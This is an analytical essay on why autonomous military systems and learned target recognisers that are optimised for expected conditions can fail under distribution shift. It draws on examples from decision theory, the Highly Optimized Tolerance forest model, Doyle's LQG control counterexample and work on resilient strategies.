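# Optimality versus resilience in autonomous military systems

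## What is meant by an optimal, a robust and a resilient military system?

Engineers can judge an autonomous military system by how well it performs in the conditions they planned for, or by how well it performs when those conditions change. The two results can differ greatly. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, but it was right only about 25 percent of the time on data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles.

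### The machines in question

The systems discussed here are mainly autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The US definition, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, also includes weapons that an operator can override but that don't need approval for each shot, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

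That covers very different machines. Air-defence batteries with automatic modes fire at incoming missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for a crew to deal with each one. An earlier Department of Defense policy allowed human-supervised weapons to do this in defence of crewed bases and vehicles. Some drones and missiles carry targeting software for the final approach, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss as "last mile" autonomy in *Stop Saying "AI"*. One Ukrainian firm sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the radio link. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses a recogniser trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues point out would make less than ten hours of cinema film. Software may do more in uncrewed combat aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which are meant to fly as wingmen to a human pilot.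 It may handle anything from navigation to the release of weapons.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on the rules for its use, not only on what it can do technically. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but operators reportedly still make the final decision to engage. A change in the rules could change how the same drone is classified.

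Decision-support software only advises. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, describes systems that help commanders observe, orient, decide and act. Israel's Lavender system, for example, ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says that a human must approve every strike. Most AI that the American military uses is also advisory. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) found mainly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

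*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating weapons and advisory tools together, because advice can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. That may well be right for regulation, but the division is still useful for studying failure. A recogniser that takes a truck for a missile launcher makes the same mistake in a weapon and in an advisory tool, so evidence about recognisers carries over from one to the other. Evidence about consequences doesn't carry over, because the advisory tool leaves a person between the mistake and the strike.

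### Optimal for what, and under which conditions?

An algorithm's objective is the quantity that people choose to maximise or minimise when designing or training it, such as hit rate or expected loss. A model of conditions describes the world in which the algorithm will work, including which targets appear, how often, in what weather and from what angle. In a system that learns from examples, the training data largely serve as this model.

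Both appear in the standard formula for a learning classifier, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out. Let $x$ be the input (an image, say), $y$ the right answer and $f(x)$ the algorithm's answer. A loss function $L$ takes the value 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The risk of the algorithm is then

$$R(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy,$$

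which is the probability of a wrong answer when inputs and answers occur together with the frequencies $p(x,y)$. The optimal $f$ is the one with the lowest risk. The objective enters through $L$ and the model of conditions through $p$. Without both there is no number to compare, and "optimal" means nothing.

Take a detector that sorts the vehicles a drone sees into tanks and trucks, and suppose that for a given image it puts the probability of a tank at $q$. Let firing on a truck cost $a$ and letting a tank go cost $b$. Firing has an expected loss of $(1-q)a$ and holding fire has one of $qb$, so the optimal rule is to fire when

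$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors count equally and 0.9 if a mistaken strike counts as nine times worse. Each rule is optimal for its own objective, but they lead to opposite decisions about any vehicle with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

The conditions for which a system is designed matter just as much. Safety engineers define them as an "operational design domain", the range of environments and uses for which they specify the system. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside this domain. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times described such conditions informally, saying that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

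A system can fail even within its design conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its design conditions, whereas a rare European sign is inside them but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. A developer who picks the training settings with the highest overall score may still end up with a detector that misses one particular sign every time, because the score is an average.

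### Robustness and resilience

A designer who does not trust a single model of conditions can write down a set of models, covering fog, dust, worn sensors and radio jamming, and require acceptable performance under each. A system that meets this requirement is robust, meaning that it keeps its performance when conditions vary within a range the designer considered in advance. Resilience is the broader ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from disruptions, including those outside that range.

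People often use "resilience" more loosely. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, Woods (2015) identified four different meanings of the word: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, applied them to military power supply, where they clearly call for different purchases.

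Rebound is the return to normal function after damage. Eisenberg's example is a deployable crew that quickly repairs failed equipment. Similarly, a drone unit rebounds when it replaces its losses and flies again the next day. Robustness, as a sense of "resilience", means hardening a system against hazards its designers expect, as when a base replaces wooden power poles with composite ones that survive storms. The Ukrainian last-mile module is also robust in this sense, since its makers knew about jamming and designed for it.

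Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits. A backup generator does this for a base in a blackout, though only as a short-term measure. An air-defence unit would show the same ability if its crew improvised another way to track and shoot down a new type of drone that its automatic mode could not classify. Sustained adaptability is the capacity to keep adapting to surprises as conditions change. Eisenberg points to microgrids, small local power networks that can support new functions. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a force that can still retrain and reissue its targeting software in the third year of a war, each time the enemy changes its equipment.

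Money spent on one of the four can work against another. Eisenberg notes that composite poles withstand more than wooden poles, but they cost more and make a quick recovery harder.

The labels also hide differences between research programmes. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) divides the subject into resilience by design, which prepares a system for "a large set of quantifiable perturbations", and resilience by reaction, which lets it recover quickly after a failure. In Woods's terms, the first is robustness and the second is mostly rebound. Bagchi and colleagues include unexpected inputs among the disturbances they care about, but a system could fit both descriptions and still have little capacity to stretch when something happens that nobody quantified.

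In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods argues that resilience is a set of capabilities for future action rather than a state that a system has. These capabilities include seeing trouble develop and starting to adapt early, and much of this usually lies with people. Targeting software whose parameters stay fixed after delivery cannot revise itself when the enemy does something new, so somebody has to notice, collect data and retrain it. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) defines a narrow system by this dependence on a human to adapt it from outside when its context changes. It therefore makes sense to call an algorithm optimal or robust by itself, but a claim of resilience usually has to cover the crew, the maintainers and the programmers as well. A weapon that operates without its crew may thus lose resilience even if its software is better than the crew at the planned task.

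### Brittleness and distribution shift

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes brittleness, the opposite of graceful extensibility, as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Every system has boundaries because its resources are finite, so the important difference between systems is how they behave at those boundaries. If a detector's accuracy holds steady as fog thickens and then drops to near chance, its operators get none of the warning that a gradual decline would give them.

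Woods links the collapse to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. An air-defence battery that can engage twenty missiles at once may perform perfectly against nineteen but be unable to engage a twenty-first. The boundary is harder to find with learned recognisers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that performance can fall rapidly even with variations that a human would expect to be irrelevant. Woods judges that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

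For learning systems, crossing the boundary is usually described as distribution shift, meaning that the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in training or testing. In symbols, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. Kriuk distinguishes four kinds of shift, and all four can affect the tank-and-truck detector.

Changed inputs, or covariate shift, means that $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, changes while $P(y|x)$, the probability of each right answer given the input, stays the same. This happens when engineers train the detector on daylight images and the army flies it at night. The right answer for any given image stays the same, but the detector now receives images of a kind that was rare or absent in training. The shift does no harm if the detector has learned a rule that also holds in the dark, but training does little to ensure that the rule is right where there were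 no examples.

Changed base rates, also called label shift or prior probability shift, means that $P(y)$ changes while $P(x|y)$ does not: tanks look as they always did, but there are more or fewer of them. Since

$$P(y|x)=\frac{P(x|y)\,P(y)}{P(x)},$$

the right level of confidence changes too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector flags 95 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 5 percent of trucks. On a test set that is half tanks, 95 percent of its flags are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, every 100 vehicles produce on average 0.95 correct flags and 4.95 false ones, so only 16 percent are correct. A detector that still attaches a probability of 0.95 to each flag will clear even the strict firing threshold of 0.9, and most of its targets will be trucks. Of the four kinds this is the easiest to repair, because anyone who knows the new base rate can recalculate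 the probability. The extreme case is a class whose base rate in training was zero. A detector with two labels has to call a new rocket launcher either a tank or a truck.

Concept shift is a change in the link between input and correct answer, so $P(y|x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. Suppose the label "truck" marks civilian traffic, and the enemy starts moving troops in the same trucks that farmers drive. The images look the same as before, but the correct answer for some of them has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this as the hardest of the commonly studied shifts. Software that only watches for unusual images will not detect it, because the images are not unusual.

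The fourth kind consists of inputs chosen by an adversary. If $A(x)$ is the set of appearances that the enemy can afford to give a vehicle, by paint, netting or added panels, the enemy looks for

$$x'=\arg\max_{z\in A(x)}L(y,f(z)),$$

that is, for any affordable disguise that makes the detector wrong. A tank under netting is still a tank, so on paper this can look like an ordinary change in $P(x)$, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat adversaries as a cause of shift and not as a separate type. Kriuk's separate heading suits war better. Nightfall does not depend on how the detector works, whereas an enemy's choice of disguise does: here $P_{\text{use}}(x)$ is itself a function of $f$, and a new version of the detector invites a new disguise.

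A real deployment can combine several of these changes. When a detector is moved from a forest training range to a desert front, the backgrounds, the ratio of tanks to trucks and the enemy's camouflage may all be different. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues described cases where $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$ change together as so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve".

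## Why can improving a system for expected conditions make it worse in others?

A change in base rates can make a design perform worse even if it involves no learning. Suppose a defender has one unit of resources to divide between missile defense and drone defense, and exactly one attack will come. Intelligence officers estimate a 0.9 probability of a missile attack and a 0.1 probability of a drone attack. The loss from an attack is 1 divided by the share of resources spent against it, so a half share means a loss of 2 and a quarter share means a loss of 4.

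### Two attacks and one budget

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two attacks and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the shares spent against them. The defender wants to minimise the expected loss

$$L=\frac{p_1}{r_1}+\frac{p_2}{r_2},\qquad r_1+r_2=1.$$

Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the drone defence to the missile defence lowers the first term by about $p_1\varepsilon/r_1^2$ and raises the second by about $p_2\varepsilon/r_2^2$. At the best split the two effects cancel, since otherwise the defender could gain by moving a little more one way or the other. Hence

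$$\frac{p_1}{r_1^2}=\frac{p_2}{r_2^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{r_1}{r_2}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_2}}.$$

The share of resources assigned to each attack is proportional to the square root of its probability. A missile attack is nine times as likely as a drone attack, so it gets three times the resources, 0.75 against 0.25. The expected loss is $0.9/0.75+0.1/0.25=1.6$. An equal split gives a loss of 2.0 whichever attack comes, so tuning the defence to the forecast reduces the expected loss by a fifth.

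If the officers have the probabilities the wrong way round, the tuned defence has an expected loss of $0.1/0.75+0.9/0.25=3.73$, while the equal split still has 2.0. Every part of the tuned defence still works, but it is strongest in the wrong place.

Tuning can reduce expected losses even if the forecast is somewhat wrong. If the true probability of a missile attack is $p$, the tuned defence has an expected loss of $4-\tfrac{8}{3}p$, which stays below 2.0 as long as $p$ is above 0.75. The officers can therefore overestimate the probability by up to 15 percentage points before the defender would do better to ignore their forecast.

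A more lopsided forecast increases both the benefit of optimizing for it and the harm if it is wrong. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the best shares are about 0.91 and 0.09, and the expected loss falls to 1.20. If the probabilities turn out to be reversed, the same shares give an expected loss of 10.85.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle worked out a general version for any number of events. In their model, as Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, set it out, the loss from an event grows roughly as $r^{-\beta}$ when its share $r$ shrinks, and the best share for event $i$ is

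$$r_i=R\,\frac{p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/(1+\beta)}},$$

where $R$ is the total budget. The defence example has $\beta=1$, hence the square root. At $\beta=0$, where the loss is logarithmic, the shares are simply proportional to the probabilities, which is Claude Shannon's classic solution for compressing data. At $\beta=2$ the shares go as the cube root. For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the unlikely event gets a share of 0.10 at $\beta=0$, 0.25 at $\beta=1$ and 0.32 at $\beta=2$. How far an optimal design neglects unlikely events therefore depends on how steeply losses climb when protection gets thin.

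Doyle and Carlson distinguish a wrong probability for a known kind of disturbance from a disturbance that existing resources do nothing against, such as a new virus or an invasive species. The defender who mixed up missiles and drones made the first kind of mistake, and a better forecast would have fixed it. An attack on the defender's computer network would be the second kind of problem. It has no term in $L$, so no choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$ helps. Spreading resources evenly therefore protects against errors in the weights but does little against disturbances left out of $L$.

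### Firebreaks in the expected places

The best-known general account of this pattern is Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. The paper gives that name to systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output despite some hazard, and explains the idea with a model of a forest.

The forest is a square grid, and each site either has a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty site, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to neighbouring trees until it has burnt the whole connected cluster. The yield is the density of trees still standing after the fire, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

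$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle,$$

with $\rho$ the density of trees before the fire and $\langle f\rangle$ the average fraction of the grid that burns.

If a forester plants trees at random, planting more densely raises the yield only up to a critical density. Around that density, separate clusters of trees join into one that spans the grid, so a single spark can burn most of the trees. At high density, the yield falls towards zero.

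A forester who chooses where to plant can go well past the critical density by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. The best place for these lines depends on where sparks are likely to land. If the forester knew exactly where the spark would land, they would only need to leave that site empty. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the lines should divide the forest into equal cells. Carlson and Doyle studied a case where sparks are more common in some regions than others. On a 32-by-32 grid with most of the sparks near one corner, they planted trees one at a time, always on the site that gave the highest expected yield. They tried only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts this way, but reached yields above 0.9.

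The resulting forest has many small cells where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. This is another form of the square-root rule, because firebreaks take up land that could grow trees, so the forester puts them where they save the most timber on average. A very large fire therefore remains possible even when the forecast is right. Fire sizes follow a power law, so big fires are rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

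Carlson and Doyle then looked at changes the design had not accounted for. They took a layout optimised for a concentrated (Gaussian) pattern of sparks and let the sparks fall evenly over the grid. The probability of a fire then grew in proportion to its size, so the cells most likely to burn were the largest ones, which the optimisation had made large because sparks seldom fell there. A random forest does not react to such a change, since no part of it differs systematically from any other. The designed forest was also extremely sensitive to flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread into the next cell, whereas small changes to a random forest do not alter the distribution of fires.

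So the designed forest withstands the disturbances it was designed for but is, in Carlson and Doyle's word, hypersensitive to others. At high density, the random forest burns down almost completely wherever the spark lands, so it is no safer. It is insensitive to changes partly because it has so little performance to lose.

Carlson and Doyle call the forest model "at best remotely connected with forest management". They compared their general formula with 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land, and the distribution of sizes fitted well. But nobody had optimised those forests as a whole, and Carlson and Doyle acknowledge that fires from before human intervention follow much the same pattern. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model and got a slope of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution of fire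 sizes, where real forests show about −1/2. A match in fire sizes would not test hypersensitivity anyway. The argument for hypersensitivity relies on the model and on examples such as the Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup computers both failed on its first flight because of the same software fault.

*Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* raises a more specific objection to the grid model. As the grid gets larger, firebreaks one site wide take up a vanishingly small share of the land. The forester can then divide the entire forest into tiny cells, including the regions where sparks are rare, and the yield approaches its maximum for any distribution of sparks. Similarly, tuning a military defence to a forecast makes it vulnerable if the forecast is wrong only to the extent that protection is scarce and the designer has to choose what to protect.

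### A control system that a one percent error can upset

Doyle's counterexample, a 1978 result in control theory, shows that even a tiny change in conditions can do serious damage, whereas the forest and two-attack examples require a large one.

A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures what a machine is doing and keeps correcting it. Engineers often design the controller by optimisation. They specify linear equations for the machine, a penalty that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort, and a description of the random noise, then compute the controller with the lowest average penalty. When the sensors don't measure everything, the optimal controller includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the machine's full state from noisy measurements. The resulting controller is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

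The counterexample has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of which the sensor measures only $x_1$:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $u$ is the controller's command, $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. Without control, both states grow without bound. The factor $m$ is the gain, or how strongly the machine responds to a command. The designer assumes $m=1$, but the actual gain may differ slightly. For example, an aircraft's control surfaces push harder when the aircraft flies faster.

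The cost to minimise is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, so a large $q$ means that the designer cares much more about errors than about effort. The optimal command is

$$u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},$$

where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the estimates. The optimal estimator runs a copy of the machine's equations with $m=1$ and corrects both estimates by $d\,(y-\hat x_1)$, with

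$$d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

To see whether the machine and its controller are stable together, one writes out the four equations for $x_1,x_2,\hat x_1,\hat x_2$ and computes their characteristic polynomial. All its coefficients must be positive. The constant term gives the condition

$$1+(1-m)\,df>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

If $q=\sigma=60$, then $f=d=2+\sqrt{64}=10$ and $df=100$, so the system becomes unstable when the true gain exceeds the assumed one by more than 1 percent. The remaining stability conditions put the lower limit at about 7 percent below the assumed gain. With $q=\sigma=10{,}000$, the upper margin shrinks to about a hundredth of a percent, and the designer can make it arbitrarily small by raising $q$ and $\sigma$ further. According to the control folklore of the 1970s, raising these two numbers would make a controller less sensitive to errors.

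If the sensors measure both states, the command becomes $u=-f(x_1+x_2)$ with the same $f$, and the characteristic polynomial becomes $s^2+(mf-2)s+1$. The system is then stable whenever $m>2/f$. For $f=10$, it is stable at any true gain above a fifth of the assumed value. A general theorem guarantees that every optimal controller of this type tolerates a halving of the gain, any increase in it, and a phase lag of up to 60 degrees (a measure of how late the corrections arrive relative to the oscillation), provided that it has all the states. There is no such guarantee when the controller relies on an estimator.

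Both controllers are optimal for the same cost. The difference comes from the estimator's internal model of the machine, which assumes a gain of exactly 1. If the real machine responds slightly more strongly than the model predicts, the estimates and the commands based on them are wrong, and for large $d$ and $f$ the loop amplifies the error. Neither the cost nor the noise description accounts for a possible error in the gain, so the optimisation removes all tolerance for that error to improve average performance slightly.

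A good objection to this example is that LQG control, repackaged as "model predictive control", is used almost everywhere in industry. Why, then, do engineers seldom report tiny margins?

One objection to the counterexample is that its disturbance is unusual, because it hits both states at once and with equal strength. Under that assumption, no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ gives an acceptable design, since $f$ and $d$ are each at least 4 and the upper margin therefore cannot exceed 1/16, or about 6 percent. More ordinarily, the disturbance is assumed to enter only through $x_2$, at the same place as the command. With modest noise the margins are just as bad, but the designer can repair them by designing the estimator for a disturbance enormously stronger than the real one. The table gives the results for $q=1$.

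| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator, disturbance on both states, $\sigma=1$ | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| Estimator, disturbance on $x_2$ only, $\sigma=1$ | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° |
| Same, $\sigma=10^6$ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| Same, $\sigma=10^{12}$ | 0.47 | 167 | 61° |
| Both states measured, no estimator | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |

With $\sigma=10^{12}$ the controller has nearly all the tolerance of the one that measures everything, but its estimator is no longer optimal for the real noise and lets more measurement noise through. So the problem is rare in practice at least partly because engineers who choose "reasonable" weights use the optimisation as a convenient way to produce a controller. They adjust the optimisation's inputs until the margins look right, rather than optimising for the noise they expect.

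A controller can also tolerate one kind of error well and another poorly. On this machine, a standard industrial PID controller, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, stays stable at any gain above a third of the assumed value. But it tolerates a delay of only 0.08 time units in the loop, compared with 0.27 for the optimal controller that measures both states. With $q=10^6$, that optimal controller still tolerates any increase in gain, but a delay of 0.0016 time units is enough to destabilise it. A slightly slow processor could therefore make it unstable, even though it would appear extremely robust if tested only for changes in gain.

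Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, accept a claim of robustness only if it specifies the system, the property that should hold and the disturbances under which it should hold. A system can be robust for one combination of property and disturbances and fragile for another, which they call "robust yet fragile". Under this definition, efficiency is a kind of robustness to a shortage of resources.

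They also point to a limit in control theory that no design escapes, Bode's integral formula. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, so that values below 1 mean suppression and values above 1 mean amplification. For a linear system that is stable without control and whose loop response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0.$$

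Suppressing disturbances at some frequencies always means amplifying them at others. A stabilised camera mount on a drone that cancels the slow sway of the airframe must amplify some faster vibration. If the machine is unstable on its own, as in Doyle's counterexample, the integral is positive and even more amplification is required. A designer can spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies or put it where disturbances are weak, but the second option depends on disturbances staying weak there.

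Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a related conflict in networks with linear dynamics. No such network can maximise both its robustness to changes in the strength of its connections and its efficiency at responding to outside signals, processing noise and carrying information over long distances. These results are stronger than anything in the forest model, because they hold for every design in their class and not only for the optimal ones. They are also narrower, and neither applies directly to a neural network that recognises tanks, because such a network is far from linear. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks show a similar trade-off.

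### Counting the disturbances that break a plan

The examples so far show how a design performs when a number in the model changes. One can also count how many things have to go wrong before a plan fails. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty.

In one example, a drone flies across a grid to a target. The shortest route passes close to some trees. The drone is certain to reach the target this way in still air, but a gust at the wrong moment pushes it into the trees. A longer route keeps one row of clear squares between the drone and the trees. On this route, the drone is also certain to reach the target in still air, and it can survive a gust.

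In this model, a disturbance is an event that overrides one of the agent's decisions. For example, a drone's software chooses "up" but the wind moves it right. The mission has a requirement, such as reaching the target or staying out of dangerous states with a probability above some threshold. A strategy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that makes it miss its requirement when an adversary chooses when they occur. An optimally resilient strategy is one with the highest breaking point.

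Since chance also plays a part, "the smallest number" can mean several things. For a strategy $\pi$, let $U_\pi$ be the set of adversary plans $\delta$ that break it and $D$ the number of disturbances in a run. The expected breaking point is

$$\inf_{\delta\in U_\pi}\mathbb{E}[D],$$

the average number that the cheapest successful plan uses. The worst-case breaking point is the smallest $k$ for which some successful plan never uses more than $k$ disturbances in any run, leaving aside runs of probability zero. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, a strategy has to reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. Its worst-case breaking point is 2, but its expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the adversary always disturbs the first decision and needs to disturb a later one only now and then. In some systems no finite number of disturbances is enough, since the agent recovers each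 time. Grover and colleagues then measure how frequent the disturbances must be to keep the agent from its goal for ever.

Some of these numbers are harder to compute than others. For a fixed strategy that depends only on the current state, an algorithm can find the expected breaking point in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Finding the strategy with the highest expected breaking point is as hard as solving "stochastic shortest path" games, for which current methods give only approximations that improve with more computing. The worst-case versions are in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly an exponential amount of time. This is an upper bound, so these problems may be easier than that. For a fixed strategy, the worst-case computation takes polynomial time if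 the number of disturbances considered is small.

The best strategies for expected and worst-case conditions also differ in form. To be as resilient as possible in the worst case, an agent may need to count disturbances and act differently after one has occurred, even in the same position. A rule based only on the current position can be strictly worse. A drone with a fixed table of responses could therefore be less resilient than possible, even if each response is sensible.

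Grover and colleagues argue that their measure, which counts disturbances, shows what the two usual approaches hide. If engineers give each gust a probability, a fragile route can look fine. For example, a route that fails after a single gust still succeeds 97 percent of the time if the probability of a gust on the dangerous stretch is 3 percent. If engineers instead assume that the wind always blows at the worst moment, they may rule out efficient routes unnecessarily. Counting disturbances lies between these approaches and doesn't require estimating how probable the disturbances are, so a wrong probability can't ruin the design in quite the way it does in the example of the mixed-up missiles and drones.

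However, the engineer still has to list what each disturbance can do, and the method assumes that a model of the system exists or can be learned from data. It also counts every disturbance equally, whether a light gust or the loss of a motor, although weights could be added. A kind of failure that nobody listed does not lower the computed breaking point, however easily it would bring down the drone, so the method measures robustness, as defined earlier, more than resilience.

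### Does efficiency always cost resilience?

An article in *Communications of the ACM* explains that robustness requires redundancy, which efficiency eliminates. Grover and colleagues take their motivation partly from *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (Vardi, 2020), a column that the computer scientist Moshe Vardi wrote in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They quote his demand that "we must recognize the trade-off between efficiency and resilience".

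Whether an efficient design eliminates redundancy depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Suppose an interceptor hits an incoming missile with a probability of 0.7 and losing the ship would cost as much as 20 interceptors. Measured in interceptors, the expected cost of firing one is $1+0.3\times20=7$. Firing two at once reduces it to $2+0.09\times20=3.8$, while three give 3.54 and four give 4.16. The optimum is three, which includes two "redundant" interceptors. If the designer had counted only hits per interceptor, the optimum would have been one. The calculation assumes that the interceptors miss independently. If a decoy fools all of them in the same way (a common-cause failure), the second and third add nothing, and an optimisation that assumed independence has overvalued them.

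Newman and colleagues made the same point about the forest. Carlson and Doyle's forester maximises average yield and is therefore indifferent between a certain small loss and a tiny chance of a huge one with the same average. Newman and colleagues gave the forester an aversion to risk, with a utility of

$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

for a fire that burns a fraction $s$ of the forest. At $\alpha=1$ this is the original problem, and lower values of $\alpha$ penalise large fires more heavily. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 at $\alpha=-3$ and to 0.888 at $\alpha=-5$, and fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared. They conjecture that such a forest also copes better with gaps in the firebreaks and with shifted sparks, since its largest cells are smaller. They did not test this, and they warn that caution could cost more in other models.

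The conjecture is easy to check in the two-attack example. The table below shows four ways of dividing the budget. The third is the choice of a defender who believes the officers' forecast but allows a 20 percent chance that it is backwards.

| What the defender minimises | Missile share | Drone share | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
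| Expected square of the loss | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| Expected loss, with a 20% chance of reversal | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| Loss under the worse of the two forecasts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The risk-averse defender gives up 0.04 when the forecast is right and saves 0.81 when it is wrong. The defender who doubts the forecast gives up 0.10 when it is right and saves 1.15 when it is wrong. The equal split is the exact optimum for a defender who prepares for the less favourable forecast, an approach called worst-case design, which has its own drawbacks as a remedy. All four rows are optimal, but they differ in the objective and in how much uncertainty the defender included in the model.

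High performance under expected conditions does not always require a single planner to optimise the whole system. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the model forest among many owners, each looking after a separate plot. As the number of owners grows, the landscape becomes more uniform and the protection follows the lightning pattern less closely. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest was still robust to the expected lightning and yet not very fragile when the pattern changed. Although this result comes from a model, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that robustness to expected conditions and fragility to unexpected ones must rise together.

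By definition, no design with the same resources can outperform an optimal one unless the objective or the conditions differ from those it was optimised for. These results therefore show that fragility comes from optimising against a wrong or narrow model, not from optimising itself. They don't give a general threshold for how wrong a model must be before the error matters. It was 15 percentage points for the defender and 1 percent for the controller in Doyle's counterexample.

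Such trade-offs also assume fixed resources. Bode's formula limits every linear controller, but most military systems are not at the limit of what their budget, sensors and data allow. If the defender has two units instead of one, still split 75 to 25, every loss is halved. The expected loss is then 0.80 if the forecast is right and 1.87 if it is reversed, both lower than with an equal split of a single unit.

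## How do learning systems come to depend on the conditions they were trained in?

The forecast in the two-attack example was two numbers that anyone could check. The forecast behind a learned target recogniser is harder to check because it consists of the training examples. Whatever is common among them counts as likely, and anything missing from them has no influence on the result.

### Training minimises an average

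A learning system has adjustable parameters, written $\theta$, often millions of them. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on a sample of $\ell$ examples $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_\ell$:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}L(\omega_i,\theta).$$

Engineers usually train a learning system by gradient descent. A computer starts with random parameters. It calculates how a small change in each would affect the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts them all slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the average loss over a large sample comes close to the true risk for that source. Engineers then check the trained system on a test set they put aside before training. Since the test set normally comes from the same source, a good score is little evidence of how the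 system will perform on data from any other.

Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) proved in *Resilient Radio Access Networks* that an event's contribution to the risk shrinks in proportion to its probability as that probability approaches zero. Their paper is about mobile phone networks, but the argument holds for any system that minimises average loss. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a tank on a railway wagon, and a recogniser always gets these images wrong. These mistakes add a thousandth of a percentage point to its error rate. Training would still produce this recogniser if it gave two more correct answers among the other 99,999 images.

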